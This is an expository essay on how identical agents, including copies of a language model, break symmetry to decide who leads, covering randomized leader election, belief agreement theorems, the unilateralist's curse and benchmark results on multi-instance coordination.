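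They also describe a faster version in which each processor records both the number of tokens and when each one passes. If chance places two tokens at unequal distances round the ring, every processor records a different pattern, and a fixed rule can pick one of them as the leader. The processors therefore don't need exactly one candidate. With one token per phase on average, a large ring needs only about 1.58 phases.

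No number of phases guarantees success, because the processors could keep making unlucky draws. The probability of this shrinks to zero as the number of phases grows, which is the best that identical processors can achieve. The processors also need to know *n*, the ring's size. Itai and Rodeh show that if they don't, any algorithm for finding it may give a wrong answer for some rings.

In *Variations on Itai-Rodeh Leader Election for Anonymous Rings*, Fokkink and Pang redesigned an earlier algorithm by Itai and Rodeh so that each processor needs only a finite number of states, which allowed a computer to check every case. They used PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of a system's possible behaviours, to confirm that a unique leader emerges with probability one in rings of up to four processors. They also proved by hand that their algorithms are correct.

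### Why the draws must be independent

These methods all fail if the agents' coins land the same way. Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a game between perfect duplicates in which each player gets 0 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they choose differently. This is the control game with *c* = 0, *d* = 1/2 and the payoffs doubled, where option 1 is leading. With independent coins, the duplicates should each choose option 1 a third of the time, and they would average 1.33. One of Schwarz's readers calculated that fair coins would give 1.25.

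But in their deterministic universe the duplicates' coins always match, so the payoff is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin gives an average of 1/2. They would do better to ignore the coin and always choose option 2, which gives them 1.

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which calculates a sequence from a starting value called a *seed*. Two generators of the same design with the same seed produce the same sequence, so if a designer seeds an agent and then copies it, the copies will draw identical numbers until something makes their generators differ. The same is true of the random sampling that a language model uses to choose its words. A pseudo-random generator is part of a deterministic procedure and its seed is one of the inputs, so different seeds work as labels that the agents don't have to know or compare.

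A designer may not be sure that the seeds differ. Let *s* be the probability that the engineers' draws are identical. If each leads on a draw with probability 1/3, their average payoff is −1/3 when the draws match and 1/3 when they are independent, or (1 − 2*s*)/3 overall. When *s* is greater than 1/2, the engineers would do better if both always deferred.

Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, found that the amount of independence a larger group needs depends on how its members communicate. In their model, identical processors act in step and never fail. Each draws random bits from one source, which it may share with other processors.

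If every message goes on an anonymous public blackboard, the group can elect a leader if and only if some source of random bits supplies exactly one processor. Processors that share a source read the same board and draw the same bits, so they always stay in the same state and none of them can be singled out as leader. A processor with its own source eventually draws different bits from all the others, and they can then all identify it as the leader.

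Private channels can allow a group to elect a leader even when every processor shares its source of randomness with another. For example, if two processors use one source and three use another, each processor in the pair can match itself with one of the three, and the one left unmatched becomes the leader. In general, repeated matching eventually produces a leader if the numbers of processors on each source have a greatest common divisor of 1. If the divisor is larger, as with groups of two and four, some ways of numbering the channels make the election impossible. Two agents need separate sources under either form of communication.

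In both cases the chance of eventual success is either zero or one. More time helps if the sources of randomness are sufficiently independent, but otherwise the agents can keep tossing coins forever and remain stuck.

Machines do sometimes share randomness by accident. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite one study that found more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices with the same random keys for SSH, a system for secure remote access. They cite another in which about one in 172 of the online security certificates examined had an RSA key that shared a factor with another certificate's key, though these keys should be random. An agent's designer can't assume that two machines draw independently just because each has a random number generator.

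Matching problems require agents to make the same choice instead of different ones. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies people who want to choose the same one of two equally good actions as their neighbours. If one person can reach everybody, that person can pick an action at random and tell the others, much like Hayward's adviser. This method needs a designated leader, so it requires the split in roles that the engineers are trying to achieve.

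The engineers could also use a shared draw, but only if they had labels such as "north" and "south". A public coin flip with the rule "heads, north leads; tails, south leads" always produces exactly one leader and divides the work fairly.

### Drawing numbers and announcing them

Independent draws work much better when agents can tell each other the results. Two identical engineers with a working telephone can each draw a number between 1 and 1,000 and read it out, with the rule that whoever has the higher number leads. This fails only when the numbers are equal, which happens one time in a thousand.

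*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* applies this idea to teams of artificial agents that learn by trial and reward. Programmers often give every agent in such a team the same neural network, which makes training faster but means that agents with equivalent observations have the same action probabilities. The paper extends the XOR game to *n* players and *n* actions, with a reward only if every player chooses a different action. Its theorem is that identical players who each draw and announce *k* random bits have the same chance of solving this game as of agreeing on an order in which to act. That chance is

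2ᵏ(2ᵏ − 1)(2ᵏ − 2) … (2ᵏ − *n* + 1) / 2ⁿᵏ

This is the probability that all *n* strings of bits differ. If they do, a fixed rule can rank them and give each player its own action. If two players draw the same string, they choose the same action, because the theorem counts every random bit they use and nothing else distinguishes them. For two players, the chance of failure is 1/2ᵏ, the same as after *k* silent attempts with fair coins. Announcing the bits replaces those attempts with one exchange. Four players with eight bits each succeed about 97.7% of the time.

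The paper calls these "shared random bits", meaning that the players draw their bits independently and then share the results. A programmer could easily misread the term as bits drawn from one seed, but then every string would be the same and the players would always fail.

The paper builds this procedure into a network design called Diamond Attention. *Attention* is the part of a neural network that determines how much weight to give each piece of information. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, broadcasts it, and then ignores any team-mate with a lower number. So the agent with the highest number looks only at the tasks, while the agent with the lowest number also takes every team-mate into account. The same network therefore gives different actions to different agents. Because the agents draw again at every step, the hierarchy keeps changing, unlike the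 lasting precedents that Haller and Crawford describe.

In the two-player XOR game, Diamond Attention succeeded every time. Six other training methods never succeeded when each agent took its most probable action, and succeeded half the time when agents sampled from their action probabilities. The formula for silent mixing also gives one half when *c* and *d* are 0. With three players and three actions, Diamond Attention always succeeded, while the six other methods succeeded 22% of the time with sampling.

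Another method, MAT, also had perfect scores in both games. Its agents act one after another in a fixed order, which is a label supplied from outside, so each can respond to those before it. The XOR results therefore support the claim that identical agents need some symmetry breaker, and show that a random ranking works as one.

Learning to use the ranking was harder than the theorem suggests. When the researchers trained two players on three actions and then added a third player, Diamond Attention never succeeded, which is worse than random play. With five players and five actions, training failed even with extra rewards to guide it. Random play earns a reward less than 4% of the time in that game, so the agents received too little feedback to find the good procedure available to them.

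The researchers also tested whether a policy trained with four agents would work with teams of two to eight. In one simulation the agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and in the other they collected food that reappeared in random places. In both, Diamond Attention did better than the two rival methods that could handle a change of team size. In the food simulation, however, removing the random ranking made little difference to its score. The agents were already in different places and saw different food, which broke the symmetry without the ranking.

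In the last experiment, the researchers trained agents on one simplified StarCraft battle and tested them, without further training, on a larger one. Diamond Attention won 49.7% of the larger battles. It won none without the random ranking, and none when the researchers replaced the ranking with *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network. But the ranking reduced performance on the battle used for training, where Diamond Attention won only 83.2% of the time and the versions without the ranking won every time.

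The paper attributes the improvement in the larger battle to structured symmetry breaking. The comparison with dropout shows that adding noise isn't enough, but agents that ignore lower-ranked team-mates also practise acting with varying numbers of visible team-mates, which could itself prepare them for a bigger team. The agents without the ranking won every training battle, so they evidently did not need it to divide their roles there. The XOR game is much clearer evidence for the value of random ranks, because its agents have nothing else to tell them apart.

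## Deciding who gives way when the agents hold different beliefs

When agents have seen different things, the difference between them may bear on which should lead, whereas a label or a coin flip has nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the reservoir engineers' telephone is working. The north engineer gives a probability of 0.8 that opening the north sluice is the better plan, and the south engineer gives 0.3.

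The agents have to settle both what each should now believe and who should act. "Defer to your colleague" could be advice about either. A junior surgeon can let her senior operate even though she thinks he is mistaken, or she can adopt his opinion and operate herself.

### Deferring in belief

A *credence* is the probability someone gives to a claim. If each engineer defers completely by adopting the other's credence, hers changes from 0.8 to 0.3 and his from 0.3 to 0.8, so they disagree as much as before. If they defer again, they swap back, and this can continue forever.

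They can avoid this by giving some weight to their own opinions. Let each engineer's new credence be *w* times their own old credence plus 1 − *w* times the other's. If the old credences were *a* and *b*, the new gap between them is

[*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*] − [*wb* + (1 − *w*)*a*] = (2*w* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

Each round therefore multiplies the gap by 2*w* − 1. For any *w* strictly between 0 and 1, this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the gap shrinks towards zero. The engineers' two credences always sum to 1.1, so both converge to 0.55.

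| Weight on own opinion | Gap multiplied by | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.3 | Endless swapping |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.45 and 0.65 | 0.59 and 0.51 | Both 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.55 | Both 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.35 | 0.71 and 0.39 | Both 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.3 | No change |

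This is a two-person case of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a network in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a fixed weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. If the two engineers use different weights, the multiplier is the sum of the weights they give their own opinions, minus 1. They swap opinions for ever only if both weights are 0, so they avoid this if even one of them is a little less deferential.

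Averaging gets the engineers to agree, but it takes no account of what either has seen. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the discussion site LessWrong gives an example in which averaging goes wrong even though the two people already agree. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random. Neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each has a credence of 0.9 that the coin favours heads, and averaging keeps it at 0.9. But when Abigail tells Benjamin her credence, he can work out that she saw heads too. There is an even chance that she saw the other flip, so this is new evidence, and his credence should rise to about 0.94.

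### Talking a factual disagreement away

Benjamin treats Abigail's credence as a clue to what she saw. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem about this kind of reasoning. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have quite different information. A person's *prior* is their credence before seeing any evidence, and their *posterior* is their credence afterwards. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

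To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that the north engineer's posterior was 0.8 and her colleague's was 0.3. We can group all the possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open by what she might have seen. Her posterior must be 0.8 in every group, or it would not be common knowledge, so the shared prior must give the event a probability of 0.8 over all these possibilities together. Grouping the same possibilities by what he might have seen gives 0.3 in the same way, but a single prior can't give both figures.

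Aumann's theorem doesn't describe how people reach this point. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can reach it by announcing their posteriors in turn and revising them. Suppose a blockage is equally likely to be in any of nine numbered stretches of a channel, and the engineers want to know the probability that it is in stretch 3 or 4, where a digger can reach it. She can tell only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and he can tell only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. They know this about each other. The blockage is in stretch 1.

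1. She says 1/3. He learns that it isn't in 7–9, because she would then have said 0.
2. He says 1/2, because two of the stretches 1–4 are within reach. She learns that it is in 1–4, because otherwise he would have said 0.
3. She says 1/3 again. If her instruments had pointed to 4–6, she would now know it was in stretch 4 and would have said 1. He learns that it is in 1–3.
4. He says 1/3, and they agree.

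A person can learn something new each time someone else repeats the same answer. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, two people can repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proves that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation. The only exception is an exchange in which someone expresses complete certainty and the other person does not immediately agree. For example, two people could say "a quarter" four times between them and then both say "three quarters". An observer with only a transcript can't tell whether two engineers are stuck or about to agree, so the engineers need a deadline during a flood.

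Two agents can agree without having learned everything they could from each other. In another example from the review, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and state their credence that they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6, whatever they rolled, so they agree and learn nothing. If Alice had said that she rolled a 6, Bob would have known the answer. The 1982 paper shows that such cases are rare. If the dice were slightly uneven in a way they both knew, Alice's credence would depend on what she rolled and would reveal her number.

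The hardest condition of these theorems is that the agents have common priors, which copies satisfy almost by definition. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on the economics website Econlib, explain that people have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. Two human experts may not meet this condition, but two copies do, as long as their procedure includes the prior and they have changed since the copying only by learning from evidence. For the theorems to apply, the copies must also revise their credences by the rules of probability, report them honestly and know that the other does the same. They must also be discussing the same claim, which they aren't if each says "my sluice is the better one".

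### Using both reports to choose a leader

After talking, the engineers hold the same credence, so a rule that uses only that credence gives them both the same instruction. If they agree that the north sluice is better, their positions can still determine who acts, because only one of them is in the north. But if two doctors beside the same bed agree that the patient needs an injection, nothing determines which of them should give it, because their beliefs had been the only difference between them.

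They should therefore choose the leader from their original reports. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the instruction a rule gives an agent that reports *x* and receives *y*. The other agent reports *y* and receives *x*, so its instruction is *L*(*y*, *x*). The rule works if exactly one of these instructions is "lead" whenever *x* and *y* differ.

"Lead if your report is higher" passes this test. "Lead if the average of the reports is above one half" fails it, because the average is the same for both agents. So averaging can't assign roles, even though it is useful for settling a disagreement in belief. "Defer if the other's report is at least 0.1 higher, and otherwise lead" also fails, though less obviously, because agents that report 0.6 and 0.65 both lead.

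Each agent should report on something that makes an agent fit to lead. If the engineers report how many working gauges they have read, the better informed one can lead. If they report only credences, the one whose credence is further from one half can lead. The north engineer's credence of 0.8 is 0.3 away from one half and her colleague's credence of 0.3 is 0.2 away, so the north engineer leads. This is sensible if both are *calibrated*, meaning that the claims they call 80% probable are true 80% of the time.

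### When to let another agent decide

Suppose one engineer can't compare reports but must say in advance whether she would hand the decision over. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) specify exactly when someone should want to do this. They use "expert" for anything whose opinions a person might defer to, including a better-informed colleague.

Under the traditional principle, Reflection, you should adopt the expert's credences if you learn them. The principle fails when the expert is *modest*, meaning less than certain that her opinions are the ones worth deferring to. Suppose she is 70% sure that hers are the expert opinions. If you learn that they are, you should be certain of it, so you can't also adopt her 70% credence.

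A weaker principle, New Reflection, is to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. This permits deference to somebody who is always wrong. Suppose either *a* or *b* is true, you think them equally likely, and the expert gives a credence of only 0.2 to whichever is true. If she learned the expert's opinions, she could work out which is true, so New Reflection lets you defer to her even though she would lose every bet she placed for you.

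Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an expert when, for any decision at all, you would rather have it made with her credences than with yours. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*:

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

Here *X* is any quantity, *t* is any number and E is your own estimate. If you learn that the expert estimates next week's rainfall at 50 mm or more, your own estimate should then be at least 50 mm. They also prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if you expect her estimates to be more accurate than yours by every measure in a broad class of reasonable accuracy measures.

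Two engineers with private information can't meet this condition. Dorst and colleagues show that if you totally trust an expert, your credences are a weighted average of the credences you think she might have. If you are certain of something, you must therefore think she is certain of it too. But an engineer who has read her own gauge knows her colleague hasn't seen it, and she would rather make any bet about its reading herself than let her colleague make it for her. So neither engineer should defer to the other about everything.

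On a single decision, each engineer may still prefer that the other choose. Suppose the quality of an engineer's evidence varies from day to day, and on an average day it points to the better sluice 75% of the time. Today the north engineer's evidence is poor, and she thinks it is only 55% likely to be right. She doesn't know how good her colleague's evidence is, so she would rather he decided. If his evidence is equally poor today, he would rather she decided.

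Power of attorney is valuable only if the recipient uses it. Nobody's beliefs are at fault here, but her 75% leaves out the chance that he hands the decision back. To include that chance, she needs to know how his willingness to lead depends on his evidence.

### A threshold for leading

Suppose the telephone has failed, so neither engineer can find out how good the other's judgement is today. Each knows the quality of their own judgement, a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and independent of the other's. If exactly one leads, each gets a payoff equal to the quality of that engineer's judgement. If both lead or both defer, each gets 0.

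If both always defer, they get nothing. If each tosses a fair coin, exactly one leads half the time, with an average quality of 0.5, so they average 0.25. The coin ignores what each engineer knows about their own judgement. A better rule is to lead only when your quality is above some threshold *t*. An engineer leads with probability 1 − *t*, has an average quality of (1 + *t*)/2 when leading, and gets that payoff only if the other defers, which happens with probability *t*. Either engineer could be the one who leads, so the average payoff is

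V(*t*) = 2 × (1 − *t*) × *t* × (1 + *t*)/2 = *t*(1 − *t*²)

A threshold of 0.5 gives 0.375. The best threshold is *t* = 1/√3, or about 0.577, where the slope of V, 1 − 3*t*², is zero. It gives 0.385.

| Rule | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Both always defer | 0 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.25 |
| Lead if your quality is above 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lead if your quality is above 1/√3 | 0.385 |
| One named engineer always leads | 0.5 |
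| Tell each other the qualities, and the better judge leads | 0.667 |

The best shared threshold is also each engineer's best response to the other:

1. Her colleague leads when his quality is above 0.577, so he defers with probability 0.577.
2. If she leads with quality *q*, she gets *q* when he defers and 0 when he doesn't, for an average of 0.577*q*.
3. If she defers, she gets his quality when he leads. He leads with probability 0.423 and then has an average quality of 0.789, so she averages 1/3.
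4. Leading is better when 0.577*q* is greater than 1/3, which means when *q* is above 0.577.

Copies should, however, calculate this threshold for both of them at once, rather than each responding to what the other did last time. If one copy's threshold is *t*, the other's best response is a threshold of (1 − *t*²)/(2*t*). If both start at 0.5 and keep adjusting this way, both move to 0.75, then to 0.29, and then stop leading altogether. Each then notices that the other never leads, so both always lead, and after that they alternate between deadlock and clash. Each adjustment was the best reply to the other's previous rule, yet their average payoff fell from 0.375 to 0.328, then to 0.267, and then to 0.

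The table also shows how much the engineers lose by not talking. Even exchanging one word helps. Suppose each says "high" if their quality is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise, and the high one leads when their answers differ. They average 0.5 overall if each flips a coin to decide what to do after identical answers, and 0.625 if a named engineer leads in those cases, which is most of what they would average by sharing the exact numbers.

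### The unilateralist's curse

In the control game, too many leaders get in each other's way. Private judgement can also go wrong when extra leaders do no harm, because the action itself may be a mistake. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

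Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to introduce a general problem. Suppose *N* people can each take some action, all want only the common good, and one of them is enough to make it happen. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether the action happens then depends on the most optimistic person in the group. If the true value is *V* and *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability that somebody acts is

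1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1. One person would wrongly take the action 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of them takes it rises to 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. This happens because the highest of many estimates is usually too high, even when each estimate is unbiased.

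The remedy is to act only when your estimate is well above zero. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best threshold is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

These thresholds come from estimating the action's value on the assumption that your choice matters. If anyone else acts, the action happens whatever you do, so your choice matters only when everyone else has decided against acting. Suppose one of two people gets an estimate of 0.54. Half of that is probably error, so her own evidence suggests a value of 0.27. If her choice matters, the other person's estimate was below 0.54, which lowers her figure by another 0.27. That brings it to zero, where acting and not acting are equally good.

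Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best rule identical agents can share in this problem is also a Nash equilibrium, as *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* shows for common-payoff games in general. He adds that if the rule tells an agent to randomise after some observations, that agent could change those probabilities without making the outcome worse. This holds only if the other agents don't change theirs. An agent that stops randomising because its own choice makes no difference should expect the others to reason the same way, and together they may lose a great deal.

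Bostrom and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, in which any one person can block the plan. Their examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic person decides, so too little gets done. The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed, so if two officers must both turn a key, each should refuse only when their estimate is below −0.54. An officer who is slightly against the plan should go along with it, because her refusal matters only if the other officer is in favour.

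### When deferring to the group leaves good acts undone

Few people could calculate such a threshold in practice, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler norms. They summarise the approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", which separates who acts from what to believe. One norm lets the tallest person able to act decide. This is a deliberately silly example of fixed seniority, but in their model it works nearly as well as the best threshold. Other norms are to follow existing laws and customs, or to hold a majority vote among those able to act. In their five-person example, the vote does almost as well as knowing the true value.

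Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when people can't hold a vote, each should act only if they think a majority would be in favour. They expect this to reduce the problem somewhat, provided that optimists realise that they are optimists. Copies may have no way to tell whether they are optimists. In the model above, a copy that knows only its own estimate should think the others' estimates are more likely to be positive than negative exactly when its own is positive. It therefore predicts a favourable vote whenever it already wanted to act, so the norm doesn't change its decision.

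The agents can also make the opposite mistake. If they all privately favour an action but each has heard only objections from the others, each predicts an unfavourable vote and nobody acts, even though a real vote would have approved the action.

Even the best threshold prevents some good actions. Suppose four people could take an action worth 0.5. If each acts on any positive estimate, someone takes it 99% of the time. If each uses the recommended threshold of 1, someone takes it only 77% of the time. That loss is worth accepting when good and bad opportunities are equally common, because the same threshold reduces the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. But someone who thinks three others could act, when nobody else can, gives up good actions for no benefit. With a threshold of 1, she takes an action worth 0.5 only 31% of the time, instead of 69% if she acted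 on any positive estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss the historical objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

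The paper replies that successful defiance may be more memorable than harmful defiance. It adds that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. This second reply limits the advice, because deferring to the group makes things worse when the group is already too timid, as two engineers are if both wait whenever they are unsure.

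Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the vote could include a wider public, which might have supported Ellsberg. One good reason to give a vote to people who can't act themselves is that some of them never acquired the means only because they thought the action was wrong. But an agent that can choose the voters after guessing how they would vote can justify almost anything, so the group has to be fixed beforehand.

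### Misjudged and overstated confidence

Comparing reports is the best rule in the threshold example, but it assumes that each engineer reports the quality of their judgement correctly. If the north engineer always overstates hers by 0.2 and the engineer with the higher report leads, exactly one engineer still leads every time. She sometimes leads when the other engineer's judgement is better, but only when the two qualities are close, so the average payoff falls only slightly, from 0.667 to 0.649. However much she overstates, the average can't fall below 0.5, the payoff if she always led. If both overstate by the same amount, the errors cancel. Copies are likely to have the same bias, so comparing reports suits them well.

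Errors do more damage when the engineers can't talk. If both use the threshold of 0.577 but overestimate their own quality by 0.2, they clash more often and average 0.324. If both underestimate it by 0.2, they deadlock more often and average 0.308.

The worst response to an exaggerated report is to correct it privately. Suppose one engineer reports 0.6 and the other reports 0.7, and each subtracts 0.2 from the other's report because they suspect exaggeration. The first compares her 0.6 with 0.5 and leads, while the second compares his 0.7 with 0.4 and also leads. If each instead subtracted 0.2 from their own report out of modesty, both would defer. Either habit causes a failure whenever the reports are within 0.2 of each other, which happens 36% of the time, and lowers the average payoff to 0.469. The engineers do much better if both use the same uncorrected numbers. If they want to correct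 the reports, they should agree on the correction and both apply it.

An overconfident agent can still be the right one to decide. Dorst and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations. An adviser is certain that a claim is true in one of them, certain that it is false in another, and 60% confident in the other two. When she is 60% confident, the claim is true only half the time. Suppose a ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the claim is true. On your own, you would refuse it, because you think the claim has a probability of one half. If the adviser decides, she buys the ticket in three of the four situations and wins in two of those three, for an average gain of 0.0875. Her overconfidence loses less in the two middle situations than her certainty gains in the others. *Local Trust* makes the same point about an overconfident adviser called Alice, who can decide better for you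 than you would yourself even though you wouldn't adopt her credences.

The adviser's confidence at least rises and falls with the truth. Comparing reports fails badly when an agent's confidence doesn't. For instance, a faulty gauge that always gives the same reading may make its user very sure, and the rule then chooses the worse judge because she is more confident. A designer can guard against this by comparing how often each agent has been right when it was confident in the past, instead of how confident it is now.

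### Exact ties

If quality can be any number between 0 and 1, two independent reports are almost never equal. But real reports are rounded, which creates ties, and copies with identical inputs always tie.

Rounding can also create a tie that neither engineer detects. Suppose the engineers' qualities are 0.624 and 0.621, and both report 0.62. If each compares their own exact figure with the rounded figure they received, both find theirs higher and both lead. With 0.616 and 0.618, which also round to 0.62, both find theirs lower and both defer. Each engineer should compare the number they sent with the number they received, so that both see the tie.

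If a tied report means that both agents are equally good judges, they lose nothing by using a label or a random draw to choose between them. But equal credences may not show that. Alice and Bob both gave a probability of 1/6 that their dice matched, so their credences could never have determined which of them should give way. If they told each other what they had rolled, the agent with the higher roll could lead, and they would need a label or a draw only when the dice matched.

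## How copies of a language model behave when they must divide roles

A language model writes text in small pieces, drawing each one at random according to probabilities it calculates. These probabilities depend on the model's *context* (the text it is working from) and its *weights* (the billions of numbers it acquired in training). Companies often run several instances of one model on the same job, so researchers can watch near-copies try to divide the work.

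Experiments with two instances of a model only partly test the theory of copies. The instances have the same weights, so they run the same procedure. But each has its own context, which may contain a name or seat number that the other's doesn't, and each chooses its words with separate random draws. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much those draws matter. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most probable next token, so two instances with the same context should act almost exactly alike. Most experiments use a higher temperature, at which instances with the same context can still split roles by chance.

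### Five philosophers and five forks

In 1965 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed a problem that textbooks now call the dining philosophers problem. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits for a neighbour to put down the right one, and nobody eats.

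The dining philosophers' deadlock is closer to a clash than to mutual deference, because each philosopher has taken a fork and is holding on to it. The two impolite browsers are stuck in a similar way, each waiting for an answer to its own offer. The philosophers still have to split roles, since some must hold back while others eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested the five language models in the table below on the problem. All five models now have successors. In each episode, five instances of one model played the philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step, an instance could take its left fork, take its right fork, put down its forks, or wait. A philosopher with both forks ate at the end of the step and released them. An episode counted as a deadlock if all five philosophers ended a step holding one fork each, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough.

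The table gives the share of episodes that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Agent | Episodes in each version | All act at once | Take turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
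| Random choice | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

When all the philosophers acted at once, a program that chose its actions at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although its interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's. Five random choosers seldom all end up holding one fork each, but if one copy of a model produces a sensible reason to start with the left fork, the other four copies will too. The intervals are too wide to rank the models.

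Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed its instructions. One version numbered the philosophers and told even-numbered ones to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. None of 20 episodes deadlocked, which puts the true rate between 0% and 16%. The rule works because philosophers 0 and 1 have to start with the same fork. Only one of them can get it, and the other waits empty-handed. A deadlock needs every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, so it can't happen while everyone follows the rule. The original instructions had already given each instance a name, but no rule that used it.

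Another version advised the philosophers to wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork, especially early in the game. This also prevented deadlock in all 20 episodes, but together the philosophers ate only 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 under the ordering rule, which shared meals less evenly. A third version asked each philosopher to predict what its neighbours would do, and one episode in 20 deadlocked. That version also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to reach for a fork at once, so the improvement may not come from prediction alone.

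Messages greatly reduced deadlock in Gemini 2.5 Flash only when there were several rounds per step. The model deadlocked in 90% of episodes with no messages and in 87% of 30 episodes (70–95%) with one round per step. It deadlocked in none of 20 episodes with three rounds and in one of 20 with five. Angluin's theorem shows that messages can't create a difference between agents that have none, but these instances already had different seats and different random draws. Several rounds of discussion let them agree on how to act on those differences. They did what they had said they would do about three-quarters of the time.

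The finding that a single round of messages is useless is less secure. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say the philosophers read the messages before acting, but the prompt they print for this condition asks for a message and an action in the same reply. If the program worked that way, each message arrived after the neighbours had already moved, and the experiment compared discussion before acting with none.

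With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, because a deadlock required all ten to end the same step holding one fork each.

### Waiting when it is your turn

When the philosophers took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 12 of 20 episodes and Grok 4.1 in five, while random choice never deadlocked. Taking turns should make the problem easy, because each philosopher sees what those before it have done, so the order of play breaks the symmetry.

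In the logs, Claude's failures were rarely the classic deadlock in which each philosopher holds one fork and waits for another. Instead, the philosophers alternated until time ran out between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't get. About 36% of Claude's actions were waits, compared with 11% of Gemini's. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that Claude has a stronger default tendency to wait, and expect that a higher temperature or an instruction not to wait would reduce it.

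This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to a mutual deference deadlock. Claude's instances had a usable difference and, much like the reservoir engineers, didn't act on it, whereas identical copies fail because nothing distinguishes them.

The evidence for a habit of deferring is suggestive at best. Hasan and BusiReddyGari compared the episodes in which Claude failed with episodes in which Gemini succeeded. A philosopher that is already stuck can do little except wait, so the deadlock may have caused some of the waiting. Claude's philosophers also held on to their forks, which a deferential philosopher would have put down.

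### Good at matching, bad at differing

The dinner table example combines several difficulties. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) isolated the basic one in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by putting twelve simple questions, such as "name a city", to 301 people and 16 language models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They collected the answers in November 2025, and much newer models now exist.

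Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if their answer matched another participant's, and the rest earned one if the two answers differed. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition. The researchers calculated the *agreement rate*, the probability that two independent answers are the same.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
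| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Both people and models responded to the reward, but instances of the same model agreed so often to begin with that they were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Models varied widely. Instances of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time when they should have differed, while instances of Gemma 3 27B agreed more than 90% of the time in all three conditions.

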